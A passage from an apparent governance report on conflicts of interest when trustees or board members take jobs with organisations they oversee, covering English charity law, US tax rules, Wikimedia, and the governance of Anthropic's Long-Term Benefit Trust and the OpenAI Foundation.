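Lowering the quorum to two would let the body act in every case in the table, but it would also let two people elect a company's directors. A better remedy is to name a stand-in for each seat in advance, and management must not choose the stand-ins.

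### Recusal, suspension or resignation

Suspension goes further than recusal. The member keeps the seat but gets no papers, attends no meetings and does not advise executives until the talks end. This would have prevented the European Banking Authority's mistake of leaving Adam Farkas with access to confidential information. It also spares the body from arguing about which agenda items create a conflict. But nobody else can fill the suspended member's seat, so suspension has the same effect on every vote that recusal has on a single vote.

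Immediate resignation lets the body start looking for a successor that day and makes the member's position clear to outsiders. But a member who has to resign at the first expression of interest may end up with neither the seat nor the job. That risk would usefully discourage casual talks, but it would also give members a strong reason to hide them. A chief executive could also get rid of a critic who was tempted by a job without ever making a real offer.

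A body that oversees one organisation could combine the measures. A member who refuses an approach and reports it the same day would keep voting. A member who responds in any other way would be suspended and have a short period, perhaps thirty days, to end the talks or resign. A member who agreed terms would have to leave at once. Recusal from a single decision would still suit narrower conflicts, such as a contract with a member's former employer, but it is too weak for talks about a job with the organisation's management.

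The thirty-day limit is a compromise. Recruiting a senior executive can take longer, and management might lose a good candidate because of the deadline. But a longer suspension would leave the body one vote short for most of a season, and management could prolong it by negotiating slowly.

### Reviewing earlier votes

All these measures apply once someone reports the talks. Earlier votes still stand, and the remaining members have to decide whether to trust them.

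After Druyun's conviction, the Pentagon's contract managers examined 407 contracts she had been involved with since 1993 and referred eight to the inspector general for further review (Department of Defense, 2005). Losing bidders also complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. In *Air Force Procurement*, Gordon (2005) told a Senate subcommittee that once the evidence showed an official was biased towards one bidder, the GAO required the Air Force to prove that the bias had not harmed the others. The Air Force failed to do so for the C-130 contract and for a contract to develop a small bomb.

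The C-130 review shows why good records matter. Druyun had pressed evaluators to change their ratings, often in Boeing's favour, and a contracting officer had told staff to delete comments that did not match the scores. The GAO could not work out which bidder should have won. The award was also hard to undo, because Boeing had been working on the contract for more than three years. The GAO recommended a new competition for the installation work and asked the Air Force to study whether to reopen the rest.

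A trust has far fewer decisions to check. The remaining trustees could list every vote since perhaps a year before the first reported contact, and pick out those where the departing member's vote was decisive or where she had changed position. They could then vote again on anything still open to change, such as a director's appointment. The GAO shifted the burden of proof in a case where Druyun had admitted bias, and doing the same to a member who had only accepted a job would be too harsh. The trustees can hold a new vote without accusing anyone, and they should reach the same result if the original decision was sound.

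The remaining members would be judging a former colleague, and often their own votes, so someone from outside should take part in the review. Reviewers also can't learn from the minutes which questions a member hoping for a company job decided not to ask, although the minutes do list the motions that members voted on.

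## Charities and foundations that hire their own trustees

In England and Wales, a charity's trustees often need permission from the Charity Commission, the regulator, before they can hire a fellow trustee. This is outside authorisation, a rule that someone with no working tie to the candidate must agree to the appointment.

### Why trustees may not profit

Trust law by default bars trustees from profiting from their office unless someone with the power to allow it has done so. Delaware company law is far less strict, since directors who know the facts can approve an executive contract for a fellow director.

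The English courts have applied the no-profit rule since at least 1726, when they decided *Keech v Sandford*. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him give up the lease and its profits, although there was no finding of fraud and the child could not have had the lease anyway. He reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. A judge can seldom discover how hard a trustee argued with a landlord, so it is simpler to stop trustees from keeping such leases.

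The same reasoning applies to a job. A trustee who helps to create a well-paid post and then takes it may have acted only in the charity's interest, but nobody else can be sure of that.

Charities also depend on donors' goodwill. The Charity Commission's *Trustee expenses and payments*, its guidance until 2025, called unpaid trusteeship "one of the defining characteristics of the charitable sector". Some charities prohibit paying trustees in their own constitutions. The *Trustee Conflict of Interest Policy* of Wikimedia UK, the British charity that supports Wikipedia and its sister projects, quotes articles of association under which no trustee may be employed by the charity or receive any pay from it.

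### When an English charity needs permission

The Charity Commission's *Employing a trustee or connected person* (2025) sets out the current rules. If a charity's governing document clearly gives it the power to employ trustees, it can do so without asking the Commission, unless the document requires the Commission's consent. If the document doesn't address this, whether the charity needs consent depends on when the trustee resigned and what they did beforehand.

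| Trustee's situation | Does the charity need authority? |
|---|---|
| Takes the job and remains a trustee | Yes |
| Resigns, or agrees to resign, after receiving the offer | Yes |
| Resigns before the offer, but took part in decisions about the job | Yes |
| Resigns before the offer and had no part in decisions about the job | No |

Resigning first is therefore not always enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a former trustee becomes a charity's safeguarding lead. She resigned before the charity advertised the job, but she had taken part in the decision to create it and to set its pay, so the charity needs authority to employ her. It would also need authority if she had only written the job description.

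The remaining trustees must conclude that the appointment is in the charity's best interests. On the application form, they must tell the Commission why the charity needs the role, how they recruited for it, how they set the pay and how they will manage the new employee's performance. They must also describe the former trustee's part in the recruitment, the risks they see, and how they handled the conflict of interest when they voted. The Commission recommends a fair and open recruitment process and wants trustees to check that the candidate did not influence them, even indirectly, to create or keep the job.

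The Commission considers the risks much greater if the trustee is the founder or chair, or if the job is senior or permanent. A trustee who takes such a job and stays on the board may dominate the other trustees, who may also find it hard to assess that trustee's paid work. When a charity needs the Commission's authority, the Commission will therefore usually require the trustee to leave the board.

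The rules also apply when the employer is a company that the charity owns or controls. If the charity is a company, a contract that guarantees or may guarantee a trustee at least two years' employment needs both the Commission's authority and the approval of the charity's members.

If a charity breaks the rules on hiring trustees, the person it paid may have to return the money, or all the trustees may have to repay it. The other trustees therefore have a personal reason to check a colleague's appointment.

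The rules cover a trustee's influence over the job but barely cover how the trustee treated the executives beforehand. A charity would not need permission to hire a trustee who was lenient with the chief executive for a year, resigned early enough and then won a post in open competition.

### The American tax rules

American charities can hire their own board members without a regulator's permission. Congress instead taxes deals that give insiders too much, under two sections of the Internal Revenue Code.

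Section 4941 applies to private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. It taxes self-dealing, which covers most sales, loans and payments between a foundation and its insiders, even if the terms favour the foundation. Insiders include its trustees, its large donors and their close relatives. But a foundation may pay an insider for personal services that are reasonable and necessary for its charitable work, as long as the pay is not excessive. A trustee can therefore become the foundation's paid director without triggering the tax.

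Section 4958 applies to public charities, which usually have broader support. It taxes an excess benefit, the amount by which an insider's pay or other benefit exceeds the value of what the charity receives in return. An insider is anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal, including every voting member of the board. Unlike the stock exchanges' look-back periods, this five-year period covers former board members who want a job at the charity.

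The Treasury's regulations exempt fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity, provided that the person was not an insider immediately before signing it. The exemption makes sense for a stranger, who cannot influence the board while negotiating. A departing board member remains an insider for five years, so one who resigns the day before signing does not qualify.

A board can protect itself by following a procedure that the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, explains in its handbook for trustees:

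1. Independent trustees approve the pay before it takes effect.
2. They base their decision on data about comparable pay.
3. They record the decision in the minutes.

The law then presumes that the pay is reasonable, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to prove otherwise. The presumption covers only the pay, not whether the board chose the right person or whether that person had been a strict overseer.

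### A board member becomes chief executive

Suppose Daniel leaves the board of an American food bank, a public charity, on 1 March 2026. On 1 June he signs a contract to become its chief executive at $260,000 a year. Similar charities pay at most $200,000, and the work is worth no more than that.

Daniel remains an insider until March 2031, so he cannot use the exemption for first contracts. His excess benefit in the first year is $60,000. He owes a 25% tax on that, or $15,000, and has to repay the $60,000 with interest. If he does not repay it in time, he owes another 200% in tax, or $120,000. Board members who approved the salary knowing it was excessive can together owe 10%, or $6,000.

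An outsider who signed a first contract for the same fixed salary would owe none of these taxes. Following the three-step procedure would have shifted the burden of proof to the IRS, but a board that had honestly compared salaries would probably not have offered Daniel $260,000.

At $190,000 there would be no excess and no tax, even if Daniel had spent his last year on the board approving whatever the previous chief executive proposed. The section penalizes only excess pay, and the prospect of an ordinary executive salary may be enough to influence a trustee with a modest income.

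An English food bank whose governing document did not cover hiring trustees would have needed the Charity Commission's authority to employ Daniel if it had offered him the job before he resigned, or if he had helped set the salary. It would not have needed that authority if he had resigned before the offer and taken no part in decisions about the post. Between them, the two systems' rules cover his pay and recruitment, but not how he voted as a trustee.

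### María Sefidari and the Wikimedia Foundation

In early 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation's chief executive, Katherine Maher, was about to leave. María Sefidari chaired the Foundation's board and was one of four trustees on the Transition Committee, which was looking for Maher's successor. Three executives, including the general counsel, Amanda Keton, were to run the Foundation in the meantime, according to The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

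Sefidari resigned on 3 June, effective immediately. *Wikimedia Foundation Board of Trustees Chair, María Sefidari Huici, Stepping Down* (Price, 2021) includes her statement, in which she said the Foundation had asked her to consider an advisory role. It then emerged on a public mailing list that she would become a paid consultant.

The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021) reported that Chris Keating, the first volunteer to respond, was "flabbergasted". Others, including Michael Maggs and Philip Kopetzky, thought the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest and a governance mistake. They also said the Foundation would never let its affiliates, the independent groups that support Wikipedia around the world, do the same.

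The critics objected to how Sefidari was appointed, and their case did not depend on proof that she had favoured anyone. The Foundation had created a paid role with a particular person in mind and had not advertised it. The role covered an area of work she had championed. The Foundation had raised it with her while she was still chair, and she moved from one position to the other without a gap. Because a chair normally manages the chief executive on the board's behalf, the critics also wanted to know whether she had been reviewing the interim executives' performance or pay while discussing the role with them.

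Keton replied on 24 June. She wrote that staff had first identified a need for help with long-term strategy and expanding the board, and had then concluded that Sefidari was the best person for the work. Sefidari had considered stepping down months earlier, for unrelated reasons, but had stayed to help with the transition. Keton had taken the idea to the Transition and Human Resources Committees, and the full board had discussed it "in principle" without Sefidari. The pay followed the Foundation's usual rates for consultants. Keton would not publish the amount, but said the Foundation would disclose what the law required in its annual tax return.

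Maggie Dennis (2021), the vice president whose department wanted the help, invited volunteers to an open meeting on 29 June.

Keton's account addresses the concern that the Foundation had invented a job as a favour. Some volunteers accepted the account, and one argued that an organisation handing out an easy job would be unlikely to announce it on a public mailing list. A short contract may also justify a lighter recruitment process than a permanent post would.

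The Foundation's handling of the conflict is harder to defend. Keton was an interim executive as well as general counsel, and Sefidari chaired her employer's board. Sefidari also sat on one of the two committees Keton consulted. Keton wrote that Sefidari was absent from the full board's discussion but did not mention whether Sefidari had also withdrawn from the committee's. She did not say that the board had voted on the contract, and explained that it does not usually discuss individual contracts. Everyone she named as having considered the conflict worked for the Foundation or sat on its board.

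The dispute does not appear to have produced a new rule. A 2024 version of the Wikimedia Foundation's handbook lets the Foundation give a contract even to a sitting trustee if the trustee discloses the conflict and withdraws from the decision, and the board approves the deal as reasonable. Trustees must give up any paid position at the Foundation during their terms. The handbook sets no waiting period for former trustees who want paid work, although it makes trustees who have reached the term limit wait 18 months before rejoining the board. The Foundation's list of policies, in a version from October 2025 or later, still dates the last update of its conflict-of-interest policy to 2016. The board may have adopted a waiting period in a separate resolution, but the handbook does not mention one.

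Other rules would have treated the consultancy differently. English law gives charities a separate power to pay trustees for services, under conditions explained in the Charity Commission's *Paying a trustee or a connected person for providing goods or services*. Charities cannot use this power to employ a trustee, so whether the trustee is a consultant or an employee can determine whether the charity needs the regulator's authority. Wikimedia Austria required express approval for such an appointment from a separate good-governance panel rather than a regulator. A similar panel could have approved or blocked Sefidari's contract before volunteers heard about it.

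### When a foundation owns the company

When a foundation owns a company, each has its own board. A member of the company's board can move into its management, which leaves the foundation's board intact, or a member of the foundation's board can move into the company.

The Mozilla Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. In February 2024 Laura Chambers, a director of the corporation, became its interim chief executive. She was meant to serve for the rest of the year but stayed until December 2025. Chambers sat on the corporation's board and not on the foundation's, so the foundation's board did not lose a member or have to judge one of its own. The length of her term is more of a concern, because an interim job that can run for nearly two years is worth much more to a director than one that ends after a few months. Her term would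 also have been too long for Nasdaq's exception for temporary executives if the corporation had been listed there.

The 2025 change of chair at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is a borderline case. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company, owns about 28% of the drug maker's shares and controls about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair, Helge Lund, and its other independent directors announced they would leave, after the foundation pressed for more extensive changes to the board than they wanted. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

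The foundation's board now had to judge a company board led by Sørensen, who was both the foundation's chair and a former head of the company's management. This was not the usual job-prospect conflict, because he did not join management. Other shareholders could not have outvoted the foundation. A waiting period for executive jobs would not have applied, and a short one would hardly help with an overlap that lasts as long as someone holds both posts. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also hold such dual posts.

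There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to competitors in the market for obesity drugs, and an owner with long experience of the business could act quickly. The foundation's board could limit the conflict of interest by having other members assess the company's performance without Sørensen, but he would still be their chair, which could influence their judgment.

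The English rule on subsidiaries would be more directly relevant to a foundation trustee who wanted a salaried job at the company. The other trustees would need the same authority as if the foundation itself were hiring, unless the governing document clearly allowed the appointment. This is sensible for a trustee whose main work is supervising a company, because the job matters just as much to the trustee whichever legal entity pays the salary.

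### What an outsider's decision adds

A waiting period applies equally to a trustee who was the best of forty applicants and to one who wrote the job description for their own benefit. An outside authority can let the first start at once and permanently refuse the second. It can also consider whether the organisation needs the job at all. With only a waiting period, an organisation could create an unnecessary post and hold it open until the period ends.

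Outside authorisation may do less to keep a trustee strict in the months before the job talks. In the earlier invented example of an executive job, leniency was worth $200,000 to an overseer who put its cost at $80,000. If an outsider refuses a fixed share of applications regardless of how the applicants behaved, leniency stops being worthwhile only when that share is at least 60%. Refusing that many would also turn away most of the organisation's good recruits.

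The outsider does much better by looking for leniency. In the same example, a strict overseer has a 10% chance of a job worth an extra $4 million, an expected gain of $400,000. A lenient overseer has a 15% chance, an expected gain of $600,000. If the outsider detects and refuses one lenient applicant in five and approves everyone else, the lenient overseer's expected gain falls to $480,000. That is $80,000 more than the strict overseer's, which only just covers the cost of being lenient. With any better detection, overseers would do better to be strict.

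| Outsider's policy | Refusals needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| Refuses applicants regardless of their conduct | 60% of all applicants |
| Refuses only applicants found to have been lenient | 20% of lenient applicants |

An outsider may not be able to recognise even one in five lenient trustees, because leniency is hard to see from outside. They would need at least the trustee's voting record, the papers behind the important votes and the dates of any contact about a job. The Charity Commission asks mainly about the role, the recruitment and the pay. Those questions work well for detecting a job made to fit a trustee, but they would rarely reveal a trustee who had stopped challenging the executives.

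An outside authority also depends on the organisation for most of the facts, and the remaining trustees may want the appointment to go ahead. They could describe the recruitment as open even if everyone knew in advance who would win. The authority could make this harder to hide by talking to unsuccessful candidates and to any trustee who voted against the appointment. It also has to be independent of management, so it can't be a panel that the executives appoint or pay.

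The two rules can be combined. A waiting period can apply automatically, so that trustees know from their first day that a quick move is unlikely, and an outside authority can decide whether to shorten it in a particular case. The Commission's rules show the danger of letting an organisation decide its own exceptions, since a charity with a clear power to employ its trustees does not need anyone's permission to do so. An organisation that adopted the combined rule would have to prevent its trustees and executives from rewriting it shortly before one of them wanted to use the exception.

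## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trustee who joined the company

Anthropic did not need a regulator's permission to hire a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whereas English charities often need it to hire one of their own trustees. Nasdaq's independence tests apply only to the company's directors. Any limit on the move would have had to come from the Trust's own rules or from company policy.

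### What the Trust controls

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the final prospectus for the November listing, the Trust elects four of the directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. The Trust has had the right to elect four since February 2026, and one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

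The right comes with a single Class T share, which has no expiry date. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until 17 September, when the company merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Accounts of the Trust's other powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the registration statement (S-1) Anthropic filed on 26 October denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

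The company's pre-listing charter helps explain the difference. It required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable AI model, and loops reads this as giving the trustees time to stop the action through the directors they elect. On that reading, trustees who want to stop a plan must persuade the directors or replace them, because they have no veto. It is also unclear how much control the directors have over the most important decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

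Trustees also work with the company's staff. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust, Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research. Working with staff gives the trustees better information than a quarterly report would.

### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees have since chosen new members themselves, "in consultation with" the company, according to its announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined (Anthropic, 2026). The final prospectus is more specific. According to Zinner, the trustees decide by majority vote and give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice. This notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but neither description explains what happens if the company objects to a candidate.

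Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, which is allowed because the company uses Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption. She also chairs the board and is one of the seven founders. She therefore learns in advance whom the trustees want as a colleague, even though the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise her.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, has served since 2023. Renewal by fellow trustees gives members some protection from management, because a trustee who annoys the executives needs only the other trustees' support to stay. The short terms also let the Trust drop a member who has grown too close to the company without accusing that member of wrongdoing.

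While in office, trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and receive pay only for their time and service. In its S-1, Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested". Its published descriptions of the Trust do not extend the ban on equity to former trustees, so a trustee who becomes an executive can apparently receive shares as soon as they start the job.

### The unpublished trust agreement

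The Trust's detailed rules are in a trust agreement, which was not public when loops examined the company's structure on 7 October. On 22 October, four days before the S-1, Bilanz described the agreement's provisions as undisclosed. Listing documents often include such agreements as exhibits, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has since published this one.

The public therefore cannot tell whether the agreement defines who is eligible to be a trustee, requires trustees to report job discussions, or makes them wait before joining the company. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust and its 2026 announcements of new trustees cover equity, pay and selection, but mention no rule on recusal or later employment.

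A second document, the Voting Agreement, was also unpublished in early October. The charter implies that the Trust is a party to it, and loops points out that it could require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, which would make their control over four seats weaker than it looks.

Outsiders have been trying to fill these gaps for years. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports the voting thresholds for changing the Trust's powers, based on a copy of the company's charter obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024, but little else of importance.

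### The founders' votes and the power to override

The founders' power comes from another special share, Class F, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

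The founders cannot use the 50.1% to fill the Trust's four board seats, but they may be able to change the Trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. A "failsafe" also allowed a supermajority of stockholders to make changes without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

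Critics quickly saw that the failsafe's strength depended on who held the voting shares, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* identified this as the question to answer. The answer has been clearer since the S-1, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The S-1 creates a separate class of stock for employees, Class E, which has no financial value and votes only on certain limited matters, possibly including an override of the Trust.

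An override that the founders can initiate affects a trustee's incentives even if nobody uses it. A trustee who expects to lose a serious confrontation with the founders may see little harm in avoiding one. Avoiding one is also the safest course for a trustee who would like to work for them.

The Trust will probably gain power as the founders leave. According to KSL, once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. Trustees' ties to management will matter more then than they do today.

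### What the Trust did while Cuéllar was a member

Cuéllar served for about six and a half months. The Trust was small throughout, because two founding members left as he arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Trustees in office afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Anthropic announces Cuéllar's appointment and the departure of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson | 3 |
| February | Chris Liddell joins the company's board | 3 |
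| 14 April | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to the board | 3 |
| May | Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had appointed, leaves the board | 3 |
| June or July | Bernanke joins the Trust | 4 |
| 4 August | Anthropic names Cuéllar chief global affairs officer | 3 |
| 21 October | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins the Trust | 4 |

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust did. Anthropic's own count supports this. When Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined in April, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the seven-member board. That requires four appointees, and Kreps, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings make only three. The date of Bernanke's arrival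 is also uncertain. Kahn reports July, while Lichtenberg, writing for the same magazine five days later, reports June. Cuéllar was still a trustee on either date.

He was therefore one of only three trustees when the Trust gained its majority on the board. If he had recused himself from a decision, the Trust could have acted only if the other two agreed.

The majority ended about five weeks after Narasimhan arrived, when Kreps left the board with three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by appointing a new director, but the seat was still empty on 7 October.

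Cuéllar's job prospects are a poor explanation for that delay. A long vacancy suited management in any contested vote, and he was a trustee for the first ten weeks of it, but the other trustees did not fill the seat in the two months after he left either. Finding a director for a company about to list its shares can take months, and Kreps may have left at short notice.

The company was also preparing its new share structure during these months. It confidentially filed draft listing documents in June, according to Kahn. The founders had an interest in how the trustees viewed plans for a founder-controlled share, but the public record does not show whether the Trust discussed or voted on those plans.

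### What is public about the job

Anthropic announced the appointment on Tuesday 4 August, Dastin reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Cuéllar would take a new post running policy, government relations and international engagement. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

Anthropic said that the trustee had stepped down from the Trust to join the company. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say when it first discussed a job with him, who raised the idea, whether he withdrew from any of the Trust's decisions, or whether the other trustees approved. It also gave no details of his pay or any shares he might receive.

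None of this is evidence that he did anything wrong, because companies rarely put such details in hiring announcements. He may have told the other trustees about the first approach immediately and taken no further part in their work.

The most important missing fact is the date the job talks began, because it determines which decisions could have involved a conflict. If the talks began in late July, they probably came after the Trust had chosen Liddell, Narasimhan and Bernanke. If they began in May, the trustee may have helped to choose Bernanke and decide whether to replace Kreps while discussing a job with the company. If they began in March, he may also have helped to choose Narasimhan during the talks.

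In January, Anthropic said that in July he would leave the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution he led, and return to Stanford University to run two of its programmes. This is weak evidence that he did not yet have an executive job in mind, since someone who did seems unlikely to have announced that plan. But anyone who knew he was changing jobs in July would also have known that the spring was a good time to approach him.

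If Cuéllar received shares, the financial stakes of his move would have been unusually large. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by late October its expected value at listing was about $1.5 trillion. A hypothetical $5 million grant at the May valuation would have grown to about $7.8 million at the later one, assuming the number of shares stayed the same. A trustee could not have gained from that rise, and the announcement does not include the terms that would determine whether Cuéllar did.

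### The empty seat

After Cuéllar left, the Trust had three members and two vacancies for eleven weeks. Stubbs filled one vacancy on 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its S-1. The other was still open when the company filed its final prospectus in November, more than three months after Anthropic said the Trust would select a successor under its normal process.

That process has no published deadline. A hurried replacement might have been a bad choice, and the Trust presumably wanted members whose names would reassure investors. But the trustees knew the listing was coming, and only three of them remained. If a second trustee had resigned, fallen ill or begun talking to the company about a job, two people would have controlled four seats on the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, assuming the agreement let them act.

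### How earlier trustees left

Five trustees have left since 2023, and only Cuéllar left to join the company. The other four departures show how the Trust has handled different kinds of conflict.

Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down from the Trust in December 2023. Anthropic later explained that he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. He already held the RAND job when he joined the Trust, so the company had nothing new to offer him in return for leniency. If anything, the concern was that his link to Anthropic could cast doubt on RAND's advice to governments. He left before any specific conflict had become public.

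Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stepped down in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He too had the prospect of another job while he was a trustee, but Anthropic's management did not control it, and a reputation for going easy on an AI company would hardly have helped him get it. The greater risk came afterwards, when he might have had to assess models from a company he had recently overseen.

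In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee and attends the OpenAI company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He now helps oversee one of Anthropic's main rivals, but he had left the Trust more than two years earlier, so much of what he knew about Anthropic's plans would have been out of date.

Bahl and Robinson simply came to the end of their terms in January 2026. Both were running nonprofit organisations at the time.

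Matheny's exit sets the most demanding precedent because he gave up his seat over conflicts that might never have arisen. Cuéllar may have been just as careful, but Anthropic gave the potential conflict as the reason for Matheny's departure and described Cuéllar's as a step in taking the job.

### The case against the appointment

Most published criticism of the Trust concerns its secrecy and limited power, and much of it applies to Cuéllar's move into the company. loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements because the public has an interest in who governs such a company. If the trust agreement were public, anyone could check whether Cuéllar had followed its rules. Because it isn't, outsiders largely have to trust the individual trustees to be independent, and Cuéllar now works for the company's president.

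The appointment could also affect trustees who have never spoken to anyone about a job. Before August 2026, the Trust had no example of a trustee becoming an executive. A new trustee now knows that it can happen within a year, in a post the company creates for the purpose. De Chiara and Schwarz argued that past hiring can influence overseers without any agreement, because they learn from it what to expect. A single case is a weak signal, but it is noticeable in a body that has had only nine members.

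The Trust also lost the expertise it had recruited Cuéllar for. When he joined the Trust, Shah said the trustees needed people who understood how AI was changing relations between governments. Anthropic then hired him for much the same expertise, and the management that the Trust oversees also gained his half a year's familiarity with how the other trustees think.

Some critics doubt that the Trust was ever much of a check. Mowshowitz sees it as a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety in particular. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the Trust's real purpose might be to free the company's leaders from shareholders' claims. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. If the more sceptical views are right,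 the trustees had little independence for a job offer to weaken. But the Trust's weakness is a better reason to protect its members from management than to ignore their conflicts, particularly if the Trust is to become stronger when the founders leave.

### The case for it

Anthropic had good reason to want Cuéllar whether or not he had ever been a trustee. He had been a judge on California's highest court, worked for three presidential administrations and helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI. The company's relations with the US government were badly strained, and The Next Web describes problems including a Pentagon blacklisting and disputes over exports. Daniela Amodei said she could not think of "anyone better prepared" to work with governments and civil society. One would expect a new manager to say that, but his record makes it plausible.

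The prospect of a job distorts oversight only if going easy on management makes an offer more likely. That link is weaker in Cuéllar's case because his value to Anthropic rested on a career that the executives could read about before he joined the Trust. He also had a secure alternative at Stanford, which gave him less reason to please any one employer.

The same facts do not rule out an influence. Several people in the United States have comparable experience of government and law, but the executives had worked with this trustee for months and could see whether he was agreeable as well as able. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each quality counted.

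Cuéllar's short service helps the company's case more clearly. The Trust's three known appointments during his term all went to people with substantial careers elsewhere, and none depended on him alone. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the board's lead independent director, according to KSL. A well-known chief executive with his own company to run has little need of Anthropic's favour, so he would have been an odd choice if the trustees had been trying to please management. But the advice Cuéllar gave in private, which has no public record, could have mattered more than the appointments.

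The move may also serve Anthropic's mission. Cuéllar said that no place mattered more than Anthropic for shaping how democracies handle AI. If he is right, he may do more good running the company's relations with governments than as one of four trustees. A former trustee may take the company's public purpose more seriously than a conventional lobbyist would. The company might have struggled to find someone equally good for the job, and the Trust could replace him.

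This is a reasonable defence of hiring him, but a weaker defence of disclosing so little about how it happened. Anthropic could have published the date of the first conversation, any recusal and whether he would receive shares, and he would have been just as useful in Washington. If he did step back as soon as the talks began, publishing those facts would also have been the best answer to his critics.

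## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Meta's Oversight Board

In May 2025, fifteen months before Anthropic hired Cuéllar, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its products and business operations. Simo was a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI's current rules are easier to examine than those of Anthropic's Trust, because two state attorneys general negotiated many of them and published the terms.

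### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

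The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that this power is not exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or amend its governance guidelines. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds the special shares, and only the Foundation's board can give them up.

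The OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors after the restructuring: the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven others whom OpenAI calls independent. All but Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board, an overlap that OpenAI said would avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. In September Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left either board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

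When the Foundation considers replacing the company's directors, most of the people voting are therefore deciding whether to replace themselves. Altman also has a vote, although he is the executive both boards oversee.

Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. This money is for charitable work, not the directors, but it gives them a legitimate reason to favour growth.

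### The Safety and Security Committee

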